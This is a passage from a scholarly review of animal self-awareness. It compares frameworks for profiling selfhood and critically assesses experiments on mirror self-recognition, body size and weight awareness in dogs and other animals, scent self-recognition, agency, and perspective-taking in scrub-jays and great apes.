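Laurenzi and colleagues match five of their elements with Birch's five dimensions and say that the other four (intersubjective, reflective, ecological and normative) have no counterpart. Some of this matching is doubtful. They pair bodily processes with perceptual richness, but an animal could see in great detail and still be poor at distinguishing itself from its surroundings, an ability that fits Birch's lowest grade of selfhood much better. The intersubjective element also has a partial counterpart in Birch's highest grade of selfhood, which draws on mindreading.

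The bigger difficulty is that some of the animal examples may show only adaptive behaviour. Laurenzi and his co-authors cite hermit crabs because the crabs rely on shells for protection. But snails also rely on shells, and spiders on webs, and reliance alone is weak evidence of a self. Gallagher took the idea of an extended self from William James, who thought a person's self may include their clothes, home and property. In Gallagher's account, we identify with these things, whereas a crab can need a shell without identifying with it.

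How a crab *chooses* its shell is more relevant. Vanhooland and colleagues count hermit crabs' success in finding shells that fit as evidence of some body awareness, though they urge caution in interpreting such results. A crab could try on shells until one felt comfortable, without storing any information about its size. Stronger evidence would be a crab that rejected unsuitable shells before trying them and changed its choices as it grew. Evidence of an extended self would be different again. For example, if someone widened a crab's shell, the crab might start avoiding narrow gaps before touching their edges, which would mean it was treating the shell's width as its own.

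The crows are a harder case for the framework. Laurenzi's group says that reflective capacities involve second-order volitions, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has something like this. New Caledonian crows modify tools to extract food, which may take planning and some grasp of how the tool works. However, a crow can do this without any attitude towards its own desire for the food. An animal that hid a treat from itself to hold out for a better one would be closer to reflection in this sense, although it could have learned to do so as a habit.

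Tool use also appears under more than one element. In crows it counts as evidence of reflection, but in chimpanzees and octopuses as evidence of an ecological self. Dung and Newen treat tool use as part of reasoning, not of the self. Without a rule for assigning behaviour to elements, two researchers could watch the same animal and draw up different profiles.

Gallagher could avoid this problem in his original theory because his aim was more modest. He distinguished a general scheme that lists possible aspects of selves from particular theories that specify which aspects are necessary or sufficient, and in his 2013 paper he mostly kept to the general scheme. Applying the scheme to animals requires one of the particular theories. Laurenzi and colleagues do not say which combinations of elements are enough for a self, so we cannot use their framework to decide whether a crab with one or two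 of the elements has a self. They leave the problem of measuring some of the elements to future research. For now, their list is more useful for identifying what researchers have neglected, such as social and emotional aspects of the self, than for comparing species.

### Modules

Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2019), ethologists at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, took the opposite route and started from what they could test. In *That dog won't fit*, they complained that researchers usually take the most advanced non-verbal abilities of humans and look for a close match in other species. They proposed starting with the problems that an animal's way of life presents. They took from Bekoff and Sherman the idea that self-representation evolved differently in species with different needs, and added the proposal that it is an array of connected skills, or building blocks, any of which a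 species may have or lack. Their examples were awareness of one's own past actions, an understanding of how one's body relates to its surroundings, and self-recognition through different senses.

They began with body size because almost every large animal that moves around has to get past obstacles. Dogs approached too-small openings more slowly than large ones, which suggested that they were taking their own size into account. *Everybody has a body* (2024), from the ELTE Department of Ethology, summarised a review in which two members of the group, Petra Dobos and Péter Pongrácz, extend this ecological explanation to crabs, bumblebees, ferrets and cats. An animal that misjudges a gap or a branch can get stuck or hurt, so knowing its own size and weight is useful.

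The group soon found apparent evidence that an animal can have some of the building blocks without others. In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021) asked dogs to hand over a toy attached to the mat they were standing on. The dogs left the mat more often, and sooner, than when the toy was fixed to the ground. Since dogs fail the mirror mark test, the researchers saw this as the first indication that an animal can recognise its body as an obstacle without recognising itself by sight. But they also suspect that mirrors are poorly suited to testing dogs. If so, the difference between the two results is weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

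The modular approach has a broad and a narrow version. In *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle*, Pongrácz, Dobos and colleagues (2023) list modules ranging from basic feedback between movement and sensation, through body awareness, to episodic-like memory, empathy and mindreading. In *Ferrets (Mustela furo) Are Aware of Their Dimensions*, Khvatov, Sokolov and Kharitonov (2023) suggest a shorter list of separate mechanisms, for an animal's own smell, weight, size and appearance, that formed at different stages of evolution. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

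Khvatov developed the narrow version in a 2026 model. He defines a module as a relatively autonomous system through which an animal uses information about its own body or actions to solve a recurring kind of problem. A module need not be innate, confined to one part of the brain or isolated from the rest of the mind. He identifies each module by three coordinates: the sense that supplies the information, the feature the animal represents about itself (the "parameter"), and the situation in which that feature matters.

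| Module | Sensory input | Parameter | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | Touch and body position, sight, water flow or similar cues | Size, shape and posture | Moving through gaps and past obstacles |
| Body weight | Mainly touch, pressure and balance | Weight, and the body as an obstacle | Standing on, climbing or moving things |
| Agency | Mainly touch, body position and sight | Control over events | Manipulating things and correcting one's actions |
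| Appearance | Sight | Individual appearance | Inspecting oneself |
| Own signals | Smell, sound and other channels | Individual odour, voice or traces | Telling one's own signals from those of others |

Each of the three coordinates has five broad categories, which gives 125 combinations, though many may not match anything an animal does. The diagram still shows how narrow the mark test is, because the appearance module it tests takes up only one combination (sight, identity and inspection), whereas the body-size module takes up six.

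Khvatov also distinguishes three levels at which an animal can represent itself. At the *implicit* level, its body shapes its movements as it makes them, as when a dog adjusts its posture while walking. At the level of *minimal self-related awareness*, it takes its own body or actions into account before committing to an action. For example, a dog might inspect a gap, judge it too narrow for its body and walk away. At the *reflective* level, it can think about, describe and evaluate itself. Khvatov considers this level fully developed only in humans and expects at most precursors of it in other animals. His modules therefore apply mainly to the middle level, where researchers can test them.

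The boundary between the implicit and middle levels is the hardest to draw. Psychologists use the term *affordance* for something that the surroundings allow a particular animal to do. A gap under a fence affords passage to a cat but not to a cow. To see the gap as passable, an animal needs only self-specifying information, not a separate representation of its own size. As in the example of the dog with the wide pack, Khvatov therefore wants evidence that the animal's own size (or weight, or control over an event) affects its choice. The choice should also carry over to new openings, and simple rules such as "take the largest hole" should not explain it. He grades the evidence by how well it meets such conditions. He admits that the boundary is still unsettled, so even the body-size and body-weight modules, which have the best evidence, might in some cases involve no self-representation.

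Dung and Newen assess agency by looking at whether an animal can wait, while Khvatov looks at whether it distinguishes events it controls from events it does not. In one suitable design for Khvatov's test, one animal can control an event, while a "yoked" partner experiences the same event at the same times without controlling it. If the two behave differently, the event alone cannot be the reason. A species could do well on one measure and badly on the other, and its two profiles would then disagree about agency even though the term is the same in both.

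### Hierarchies and rankings

| | What the profile describes | Is there a hierarchy? | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch and colleagues | Conscious experience, with selfhood as one of five dimensions | Not between dimensions, but selfhood has three ordered grades | There are tests for every dimension, but no standard set that ranks species |
| Dung and Newen | Evidence of consciousness, and conscious experience on ten dimensions | Not between dimensions, but one whole profile can exceed another | There are tests for every dimension, but no way yet to compare the intensity of feelings across species |
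| Laurenzi and colleagues | The self, as a pattern of nine elements | No | Only in part: some elements have examples but no agreed tests |
| Khvatov | The use of information about one's own body, actions and identity | Not between modules, but there are three levels | Yes for the five modules, hardly at all for the reflective level in animals |

All four reject a single ranking of species, but only Laurenzi's group uses no order of any kind. Khvatov says his levels are not an evolutionary ladder and that species may show them in a mosaic. But he also describes the implicit level as the basis of self-representation, which is close to DeGrazia's view. These positions are compatible if the order applies within each module. A species could then take its weight into account in advance, as the middle level requires, while responding to its size only implicitly.

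Dung and Newen allow some species to rank above others overall. If one species scores higher than another on some dimensions and lower on none, they say the two may belong to the same "family" of profiles, with the first a stronger version of the second. Rodents score no higher than primates on any dimension, so they say that primates have a "higher level" of consciousness in this limited sense. If each species scores higher on at least one dimension, as the invented climber and hoarder did, the two belong to different families and neither ranks above the other.

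These families can overlap, so they do not divide species into separate groups. Suppose a third invented species scored 3 on both knowledge of its body and memory of its past. It would share a family with the climber, which has 3 and 1, and with the hoarder, which has 1 and 3, but the climber and the hoarder would not share a family with each other. Comparing species two at a time can therefore show which profiles exceed which, but it cannot sort animals into types of mind.

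### Memory, mindreading and metacognition

The deepest disagreement is over which abilities belong in a profile of self-awareness at all.

| Ability | Birch and colleagues | Dung and Newen | Laurenzi and colleagues | Khvatov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising oneself in a mirror | Selfhood | Unity of the self | Psychological and cognitive | Appearance |
| Episodic-like memory | Temporality | Unity of the self | Psychological or narrative | Only if it represents the animal itself |
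| Mindreading | Selfhood, when turned inward | Reasoning | Intersubjective | Only if it represents the animal itself |
| Monitoring one's own uncertainty | No test under selfhood | Reasoning | No clear place | Only if it represents the animal itself |

Khvatov has the strictest rule for what counts as a module. He accepts that memory, mindreading and metacognition may rely on self-representation or build on it, but he counts them as modules only when they directly represent the animal's own body, actions, agency or individual identity. The Budapest group includes memory and mindreading more freely. Lenkei and colleagues, for example, mention episodic-like memory in dogs as a component of self-representation that researchers have already tested, citing an experiment in which dogs recalled what others had done. That experiment would not count under Khvatov's rule, because the dogs' memories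 were about someone else. A dog's memory of its own actions would be a much better candidate.

An advantage of Khvatov's rule is that it doesn't count every sophisticated ability as self-awareness. A jay may remember that there are worms under a certain bush and that they will soon rot. This memory is impressive, but it is about worms, a place and a time. Similarly, a chimpanzee that works out what a rival can see is representing the rival, not itself. If such abilities counted automatically, a clever species would score high on self-awareness just for being clever, and we could no longer use the profiles to test whether self-awareness and general intelligence are correlated.

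There is also a good argument for the broader approach, because knowing what one remembers, or that one is unsure, is self-awareness in about as plain a sense as any. Yet Khvatov's list covers the body, actions, agency and identity, but not mental states. Read literally, it would include a rat that represented its own width but exclude a monkey that represented its own uncertainty. His account of the reflective level does include the ability to relate to one's own self-representation, but he reserves most of that level for humans. The rule may therefore favour bodily abilities partly because they are easier to test, since an experimenter can measure a dog's chest directly but has to infer whether the dog is unsure.

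Khvatov gives a broader version of the rule in the same article, when he first discusses memory and mindreading. He says their relevance depends on whether they concern aspects of the individual, and here his examples also include the individual's continuity over time and its social position. This version would admit an animal's memory of its own past and its knowledge of its own rank. Adding the animal's own mental states would be a small further step, and it would keep the rule's most useful feature, which is that abilities are included for what they represent and not for how advanced they are. For each experiment, researchers would then have to ask whether the animal needed information about itself to succeed. Skipping a hard trial would belong in a monkey's self-awareness profile if the monkey was responding to its own uncertainty, but not if it had only learned that certain pictures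 usually lead to mistakes.

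## What do tests of bodily self-awareness show?

Bodily self-awareness covers an animal's appearance, size, weight and smell, the effects of its movements, and which body parts are its own. An animal could have good information about one of these and little about another. Researchers study these aspects with different tests, and animals can usually pass a test in more than one way.

### Appearance

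The mark test concerns only how an animal looks. *Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) lists chimpanzees, orangutans, dolphins, elephants and cleaner wrasse among the species that have passed, along with two birds, the magpie and the Indian house crow. Carrion crows and ravens preen or scratch themselves in front of a mirror but fail the mark test. Some humans fail too. In a study the paper cites, only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years passed, compared with 60 to 85 per cent of Western middle-class children at 20 months. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 80 lacked self-awareness.

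Even in chimpanzees, the early evidence was weaker than Gallup's 25-fold increase in touches suggests. His early papers gave totals for whole groups, so readers could not see how many animals had responded. Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates: further reflections create a hall of mirrors*, looked at results from other laboratories. In one experiment, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks an average of 2.5 times in half an hour without a mirror and 3.9 times with one. In another, only one of 11 touched the marks more with the mirror, and the average fell from 3.3 to 2.9. She argued that recovery from an anaesthetic could easily produce differences this small.

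Heyes asked researchers to compare touches to marked and unmarked spots, with and without the mirror. The 1997 experiment that Gallup and colleagues cite largely resolves her concern about the anaesthetic, but the low averages still suggest that many chimpanzees ignore the marks. Heyes also denied that a clear pass would show a self-concept.

Researchers dispute why cleaner wrasse scrape themselves when they see a parasite-like mark in the mirror. An instinctive reaction to parasites does not fully explain it. If the wrasse took the reflection for another fish, we might expect them to bite at the spot in the glass, since that is how they remove parasites from other fish. De Waal suggests that the injected mark also irritates the skin, which would help explain why they scrape their own throats instead. Testing a mark that looks like a parasite but causes no irritation would help decide between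 these explanations.

Macaques have passed the mirror test only after training. Neng Gong's group in Shanghai sat rhesus macaques in front of a mirror and shone a laser on their faces, irritating the skin so that the monkeys could feel the spot they saw. After several weeks, most of them touched marks that they could see but not feel. They also began to use the mirror to look at other parts of their bodies, which the researchers had not taught them to do. This suggests that the training taught them more than the response needed to pass. It may have helped them connect the body they saw with the one they felt.

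Like de Waal's capuchins, roosters fail the mark test but treat their reflection differently from another animal. A rooster that sees a bird of prey usually calls a warning if another chicken is in view but keeps quiet if it is alone. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe an experiment in which roosters saw the shadow of a bird of prey and did not warn their reflection, even when another rooster was behind the mirror. Maldarelli and Güntürkün conclude that the rooster knows its reflection is not another bird. That is possible, but the rooster may instead see a bird that copies its every movement and is too odd to prompt a warning.

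### Size and shape

Dogs often have to judge whether they can fit through a gap. Lenkei and colleagues measured each dog and set it in front of a wall with one adjustable opening, while someone called it from the other side. In their first experiment, 32 dogs repeatedly faced an opening as wide as their chest and either as high as their shoulders or a third of that height. On the last trial, the opening was two-thirds of shoulder height, which was still high enough to get through. The dogs reached it more slowly than the large opening but faster than the small one.

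In a second experiment, with 42 dogs, the researchers shrank the opening step by step until the dog did not go through, then made it one step larger. Nineteen dogs did not try the opening that was too small, but only six did not try the enlarged one. Whether the dogs tried an opening is more informative than their speed, because they approached both openings about equally slowly. Their recent failure may have made them wary of the enlarged one.

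When a test has only one opening, a dog that hesitates may just be less eager to reach the person on the other side. Starić, Arnauer and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception*, therefore gave 49 dogs a choice of two openings with food behind them. Lenkei and colleagues had avoided this design because a dog can succeed by always taking the more comfortable opening. The results do not quite fit that strategy, because size seems to have mattered most when it determined whether the dogs could get through. When one opening was too low and the other just high enough, the dogs tried the passable one first about 97 per cent of the time. When both were high enough, they showed no preference in their first attempts, although they eventually went through the larger one more often.

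In both experiments, the researchers scaled the openings to each dog, so the dogs could not all have succeeded by avoiding openings below the same fixed height. Each dog could still have learned from everyday life which openings were too small for it, but the dogs did not need to learn this during the experiment. In Pongrácz and colleagues' experiment, 68 dogs could reach a treat behind a transparent fence by taking either a two-metre route through a door or a seven-metre detour. The first time they met an open door, most dogs went around if it was small and used it if it was large. It made no difference whether they had already made one detour or three.

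Even so, a dog can respond to openings that fit it without representing its own size. When a dog on level ground looks straight ahead at a doorway, its line of sight meets the doorway at the height of its eyes, so it can see whether the top is above or below eye level. A corgi and a greyhound could both follow the rule "slow down when the top is below eye level", and each would slow down for doorways that were low for its own body. Both would be perceiving an affordance without using any stored information about their height.

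*Can Dogs Limbo* treats dogs' behaviour at openings in terms of bodily self-awareness. The researchers lowered the top of an opening until each dog no longer fitted through. The final height correlated with the heights of the dog's eyes, shoulders and elbows. We would expect this result if dogs represented their own height, but also if they only compared the top of the opening with their eye level.

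An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing an animal's body while leaving its eyes in the same place, for example by feeding a snake a large meal. Khvatov, Sokolov and Kharitonov (2019), in *Snakes Elaphe Radiata May Acquire Awareness of Their Body Limits*, let 20 young rat snakes escape from a bright chamber through holes into a dark shelter. They fed ten of them a mouse, which made them too wide for a hole they had been using. These snakes learned to use a larger hole, and later chose it wherever the experimenters put it. However, they first learned by trial and error, and the right hole was always the largest. Avoiding the old hole the first time they met it after eating would have been much harder to explain without information about their own width.

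Awareness of body size may also be separate from awareness of body shape. Starić and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive on whether dogs know their own shape. Several dogs hit their backs on the top of a low, wide opening, as though they knew they would fit but not how to hold their bodies. Dogs with agility training (running an obstacle course) reached the food faster but judged size no better than other dogs. The trained dogs also preferred low, wide openings to tall, narrow ones, even though they had to duck, perhaps because they were used to ducking on agility courses.

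### Weight and the body as an obstacle

Starić and colleagues describe an experiment on weight in which 25 rats had to cross one of three bridges to reach a reward. One bridge was fixed, and the other two tipped like see-saws. Eight rats learned to tap a bridge with their paws before crossing, 12 gave up after a few falls, and five kept trying without finding a way to choose. The eight that tapped could have succeeded without knowing their own weight, because tapping shows whether a bridge moves. A better test of whether rats know their own weight would require them to recognize that a bridge strong enough for a mouse would not hold a rat.

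An animal's weight can also get in its way. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, asked Asian elephants to stand on a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to an experimenter. The elephants stepped off the mat more often when they needed to than when they did not. But an animal might simply walk away whenever something it pulls is stuck. To check this, researchers have to compare the mat with something stuck for another reason, and it is difficult to anchor an object so firmly that an elephant cannot move it.

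Dogs are weaker, so Lenkei and colleagues could compare what they did when a toy was attached to the mat they stood on and when it was fixed to the ground. On the first trial, 27 of 32 dogs left the mat when the toy was attached to it, compared with 14 of 32 when the toy was fixed to the ground. Dogs more often left with the toy still in their mouths when it was attached to the mat. When dogs stepped off, they handed the toy over or tried to in 77 of 113 trials. Dogs that left when the toy was fixed to the ground had more often let go of it first, as if they had given up.

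The best simpler explanation is that the dogs left the mat because they felt it move under their paws. To test this, an experimenter tugged the mat with a rope, and only five of 49 dogs stepped off. This is good evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because these dogs, unlike those in the main test, had nothing to fetch.

Another possibility is that the dogs pulled themselves off the mat by accident. The toy attached to the ground could move only about five centimetres, but the one attached to the mat could move further, so a dog tugging at it might have ended up off the mat without understanding why the toy was stuck. The researchers therefore looked at the dogs' hind feet, which could leave the mat equally easily in both conditions. Over all four trials, the hind feet left sooner when the toy was attached to the mat, but there was no clear difference on the first trial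 alone. Some of the dogs' apparent understanding may therefore have come from practice during the experiment.

### Own scent

In *Smelling themselves* (2017), Horowitz adapted the mark test for dogs by replacing the reflection with the dog's own urine and the dye with an added smell. Thirty-six dogs with experience of scent games could sniff pairs of tins. They spent longer on their own urine when it contained a piece of diseased tissue from another dog. But they spent about as long on the tissue alone, so they may have been interested only in the tissue. Horowitz then tested 12 other dogs with aniseed instead. They sniffed their own urine mixed with aniseed for longer than either their urine alone or aniseed in water.

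The second experiment makes it unlikely that the dogs simply liked the added smell, but they may find two smells together more interesting than one, or notice any change in a familiar smell. Cazzolla Gatti's *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* quotes Gallup and James Anderson's objection that dogs might respond the same way to a change in the smell of a companion dog or an owner. Horowitz's data make this objection hard to dismiss. In the first experiment, 13 dogs spent about as long investigating the urine of a dog they lived with as their own, so they may have treated both simply as familiar. Horowitz suggested testing this by adding a new smell to a companion's urine.

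Gallup and Anderson also pointed out that Horowitz had not reported any dogs sniffing their own bodies after smelling the altered sample, which would have been like touching the mark in a mirror test. Cazzolla Gatti replied that some dogs in his own earlier experiment did stop to sniff themselves. But there were only four dogs, he had not altered their urine, and they were also sniffing one another. He admitted the behaviour was hard to interpret.

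*Olfactory self recognition in two species of snake* (Freiburger, Miller and Skinner, 2024) included the control that Horowitz's study lacked. The researchers wiped damp cotton pads along the bellies of snakes and added olive oil to some pads as a mark. Each snake then spent 20 minutes in an arena with a pad at each end. The researchers counted long tongue-flicks, in which a snake waves its tongue at least four times before drawing it back in.

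Eastern gartersnakes made more long flicks towards their own scent mixed with oil than towards their own scent alone or oil alone. They also preferred their own scent with oil to another familiar snake's scent with oil. The Bayes factor for this last comparison was 156, meaning the data were 156 times more probable if the snakes had a preference than if they had none. Adding oil to the familiar snake's scent made no clear difference. This counts strongly against the idea that the snakes were only interested in new mixtures or in changes to any familiar smell.

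A narrower objection about familiarity remains. A snake's own scent is always with it, whereas the other snakes were ones it had met in earlier experiments. The snakes might notice a change in their own scent most easily because they know it best, without recognizing it as their own. Researchers could test this by keeping a snake with a constant artificial scent and then altering that scent. The preference also appeared only in long flicks, not in short flicks or in the time a snake spent near each pad. Long flicks may be the best sign that a snake is investigating something, but a result that appears in only one of three measures needs repeating.

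Ball pythons showed no preference. Freiburger and colleagues suggest this may be because they are less social than gartersnakes. Johannes Brandl of the University of Salzburg, quoted in Tomorrow's World Today, thinks the self-recognition interpretation only becomes plausible if researchers can show a correlation with social behaviour. He suggests that some snake species may just be more inclined to interact during tests. This might explain why the pythons showed no preference, but it does not explain why the gartersnakes preferred their own altered scent to another snake's. The sociality hypothesis is hard to judge from two species, especially since these two also hunt differently and the researchers kept the gartersnakes in groups but the pythons alone.

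### Agency and ownership

Pigeons have at least one ability that a sense of agency, the sense of controlling events, would require. Maldarelli and Güntürkün report that pigeons can tell live video of themselves from a recording. When experimenters delayed the video by one to seven seconds, the pigeons' response rate varied with the delay. The birds seem to have noticed how closely the picture followed their movements. They could do this without registering that they were causing the picture to move, just as a person can notice that two clocks tick together without thinking that one drives the other. A pigeon that made unusual movements when it was unsure, to see whether the picture followed, would be stronger evidence of a sense of agency.

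Lenkei and colleagues think dogs may distinguish the effects of their own actions from outside events, because the dogs reacted differently when they moved the mat themselves than when the experimenter tugged it. But the dogs were fetching a toy in only one of these situations, so the task might explain the difference. Researchers could test this better by having the dogs try to fetch the toy in both situations, with the mat moving in the same way each time.

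To test ownership, Sumire Kawashima and Yuzuru Ikeda adapted the rubber-hand illusion for octopuses in 2025. They hid one of the octopus's arms from it, placed a false arm in its view, and stroked both at the same time. When they pinched the false arm, the octopus reacted defensively, as if they had pinched its own.

A simpler explanation is that the octopus had learned to expect a touch whenever it saw one on the false arm, and so expected the pinch to hurt. Changing the false arm's position could test this. People tend to lose the illusion if the rubber hand lies at an impossible angle, even though the strokes they see and feel still coincide. Learned expectation alone should not depend on the angle, so an animal that reacts to a pinch only when the false limb is in a natural position is doing more than predicting a touch. Even then, its behaviour would not show whether the limb feels like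 its own, as the rubber hand does to people who describe the illusion.

### Dogs and the mark test

Dogs fail the mark test, but they usually choose openings they can fit through, and in the body-as-obstacle task many step off a mat that they are holding down. Toddlers, by contrast, begin to pass the mark test and the obstacle task at about the same age. Lenkei and colleagues cite a proposal that both tasks depend on knowing how one's own movements relate to events in the world. If so, dogs that solve the obstacle task should also be able to recognise themselves, unless something about mirrors prevents them.

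That may well be what happens, since dogs rely so heavily on smell. But the two tests also require different information. Psychologists distinguish the *body schema*, a model of the body that guides movement, from the *body image*, which is what one perceives or believes about one's body. Vanhooland and colleagues urge researchers to work out how much each contributes to success in these tests. A dog might get through an opening using only its body schema, or even just the rule about eye level, while the mark test requires it to connect a mirror image with its own body. Dogs' different results on the two tests might therefore reflect a difference in what they know about their bodies, as well as their lack of interest in mirrors.

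The dog's results on size and shape do not depend on mirrors. A dog that correctly judges it can get through a low opening but then bangs its back on the top seems to know more about its size than its shape. This is only a hint, because Starić and colleagues could not count the collisions reliably on their videos. They also note that nobody has systematically tested all the main components of body-awareness in any single species. Until someone gives the same dogs the whole set of tests, we cannot tell whether dogs that judge openings well also step off the mat.

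## Do animals represent themselves in relation to others?

Social self-awareness means representing oneself as one individual among others. A wolf has it if it represents its own standing in the pack as well as which pack-mates are strong or weak. DeGrazia's social kind of self-awareness, which is awareness of one's position in a group, fits this definition.

An animal can live in a group without representing itself in relation to others. A herring can keep its place in a school just by staying a certain distance from its neighbours. Recognising others requires knowledge about them, not about oneself, and empathy can be a response to another's feelings with no thought of oneself, as when one baby's crying sets off another's. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a 2026 paper comparing humans with rats, scores several of these abilities separately. Rats recognise each other from one occasion to the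 next, for example, but nobody has shown that they anticipate what another rat will do beyond the present situation.

*Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (Hauser, 2026) makes the definition more precise with a distinction like the earlier one between a dog looking at a bone and a lost visitor reading a map. *Egocentric* information relates things to the animal without representing the animal itself. An *allocentric* map relates places to one another, so the animal has to mark its own position to use it. Fruit bats seem to have such maps. When researchers released some in a deep crater about 80 kilometres from their cave, the bats flew around at random until they had cleared the cliffs, then headed home.

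Hauser argues that animals can also represent other things in these two ways. In social life, an animal might represent each companion only by what that companion means to it, such as danger or help. Or it might represent itself and its companions as individuals of the same sort, each with a rank, allies and knowledge, and only this second way is social self-awareness.

### Recognising individuals and knowing one's rank

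Telling individuals apart is the weakest evidence of social self-awareness, even when an animal does it well. Hauser describes an experiment with scrub-jays, members of the crow family, in which one bird watched a jay hide food in one tray and a different bird watched it hide food in a second. When the jay later recovered its food in front of the first observer, it often moved the food in the first tray and left the second tray alone. In front of the second observer, it did the reverse. The jay seems to have remembered which bird had watched it use which tray, but that memory could be entirely about the other birds.

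An animal's own rank is relevant because it is a relation between the animal and others. Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, discuss a finding that scrub-jays moved more of their food after a dominant bird had watched them hide it than after a subordinate had. However, a jay might simply treat a dominant bird as frightening, which requires it to represent a threat to itself but not its own rank.

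The monkey described earlier would be better evidence. It defers to a newcomer after watching the newcomer defeat a rival that had beaten the monkey. But it might only conclude that the newcomer is more frightening than the rival. Fear would be a weaker explanation if a monkey lost a fight and then avoided challenging bystanders that had seen it lose, but still challenged equally strong ones that had not. This monkey would be treating its own defeat as something that others can know about.

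### Jays that have been thieves

In experience projection, an animal uses its own experience of a situation to predict what another individual will perceive or do in it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2001 experiment in which Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton tested three groups of seven hand-raised western scrub-jays. In an earlier study, one group had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it, another had watched but never stolen, and the third had stolen food after hearing, but not seeing, another jay hide it.

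Each jay now hid worms in a tray of sand, either in view of another jay or with a towel blocking the other bird's view. Three hours later, it got the tray back in private, along with a new tray. It could eat the worms it dug up or hide them again. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that the jays re-hid.

| Past experience | After hiding them in view | After hiding them in private |
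|---|---|---|
| Watching and stealing (first run) | 44% | 6% |
| Watching and stealing (repeat with the same birds) | 28% | 8% |
| Stealing only | 44% | 9% |
| Watching only | 10% | 6% |

The thieves that had been watched re-hid their worms mostly in new places, which the observer did not know about. Jays from the first group also hid food in one tray in view and in another in private, one straight after the other. They later re-hid 45 per cent of the worms they recovered from the tray used in view and 4 per cent of those from the private tray, so they were not just uneasy after being watched.

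The usual interpretation is that a jay that has stolen expects other jays to steal too, which *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, sums up as "it takes a thief to know a thief". This may be right, but the third group is harder to explain this way. In the earlier study, those birds had stolen by searching, without having seen where the food was. They therefore did not learn from stealing that a bird that sees a hiding place can rob it later, yet they re-hid food far more after being watched. They might have combined their experience of theft with something they already knew about watching.

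Stealing might instead have taught the jays something simpler, that trays can move from one cage to another. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that a jay in the next cage cannot normally reach the food, so the bird hiding it may see no threat. Only the thieves had learned that the trays can move. Researchers could test this explanation by letting jays that have never stolen watch someone move the trays. If those jays then began re-hiding their food, it would show that jays don't need to have stolen to do so.

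The comparison between thieves and non-thieves is also less reliable than the table suggests. The experimenters tested whether being watched made a difference within each group, but not whether that difference was larger in one group than in another. With seven birds in each group, comparing the differences required a separate test.

Van der Vaart and colleagues also proposed a more general explanation, based on stress. They simulated a jay that re-hides food when stressed. Being watched stresses it, so it moves its food more, and later it misremembers where the food is. It then finds empty holes, which stress it further and make it re-hide more. The simulated jay behaved much like real ones without remembering that anyone had watched it. In a 2013 reply, *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, James Thom and Clayton tested whether the stress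 of losing food to theft makes jays hide more, and rejected the stress explanation. But their reply doesn't rule out the simpler lesson about trays, because a jay can learn that a neighbour is a threat without becoming stressed and forgetful.

Related findings in Eurasian jays have held up poorly. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, some of which repeated earlier work, and found little evidence that the jays responded to what an observer could see or wanted. In one experiment, seven jays could hide nuts in a tray that the observer could see or in one that it could not. Half the time, the observer had just eaten its fill of the same nuts, so it should have been less interested in stealing them. The jays should have preferred the hidden tray most when the observer still wanted the nuts. Instead, they put a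 median of 17 per cent of their nuts there in that case and 50 per cent when the observer was full, though a difference in so few birds could easily be chance. The experiments did not directly test whether thieves behave differently, but the results weaken the wider case that jays protect their food by considering another bird's point of view.

### The behaviour-reading objection

Even if the result with the thieves is sound, critics can say that the jays read behaviour and not minds. A jay that hides food in view of another bird can see that bird, and often sees its head turned towards the food. The jay could follow a rule such as "move food that you hid in front of another bird" without any idea of what the other bird has seen. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) point out in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* that letting the jay recover its food in private doesn't solve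 this problem, because the jay may remember where the other bird was looking.

A jay could easily learn such a rule. *Development of cognition in corvids*, a 2026 review, notes that young birds might start protecting their food simply because they recover more of it when they hide it alone. The same objection applies to other species whenever seeing goes together with a visible cue, such as open eyes or a turned head, because a rule about the cue predicts the same behaviour as an understanding of seeing.

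In 1998, Cecilia Heyes, who criticised Gallup's mark test, proposed a way to test whether animals understand what others can see. An animal first tries on unfamiliar goggles to learn whether it can see through them. It then meets someone else wearing them. If the wearer's behaviour doesn't show whether the goggles are see-through, the animal must rely on its own experience to judge whether the wearer can see.

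### Apes and the barrier

In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues replaced the goggles with a cloth barrier (*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*). They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans. For about five minutes, an experimenter held food and other objects beside and then behind the barrier. The cloth was see-through from close up for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two barriers looked the same from a distance.

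The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video. A man sees someone in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the costumed character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds.

An ape that thinks the man could not see through the barrier should expect him to search the first box. An ape that thinks he could see should have no particular expectation, because the object has gone. An eye tracker recorded how long each ape looked at the first box (*T*) and at the other box (*D*), and the researchers calculated a score:

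(*T* − *D*) / (*T* + *D*)

The score is 1 if an ape looks only at the first box, −1 if it looks only at the other, and 0 if it divides its time equally. Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier scored above 0, while those that had experienced the see-through one showed no clear preference. Chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least this large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.033).

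This design answers the simple version of the behaviour-reading objection. All the apes saw the same actions, and none had seen anyone else use the barrier, so no cue in the video can explain why the groups differed. The two groups also paid equal attention to the object as it moved, so it is unlikely that one group followed the story better.

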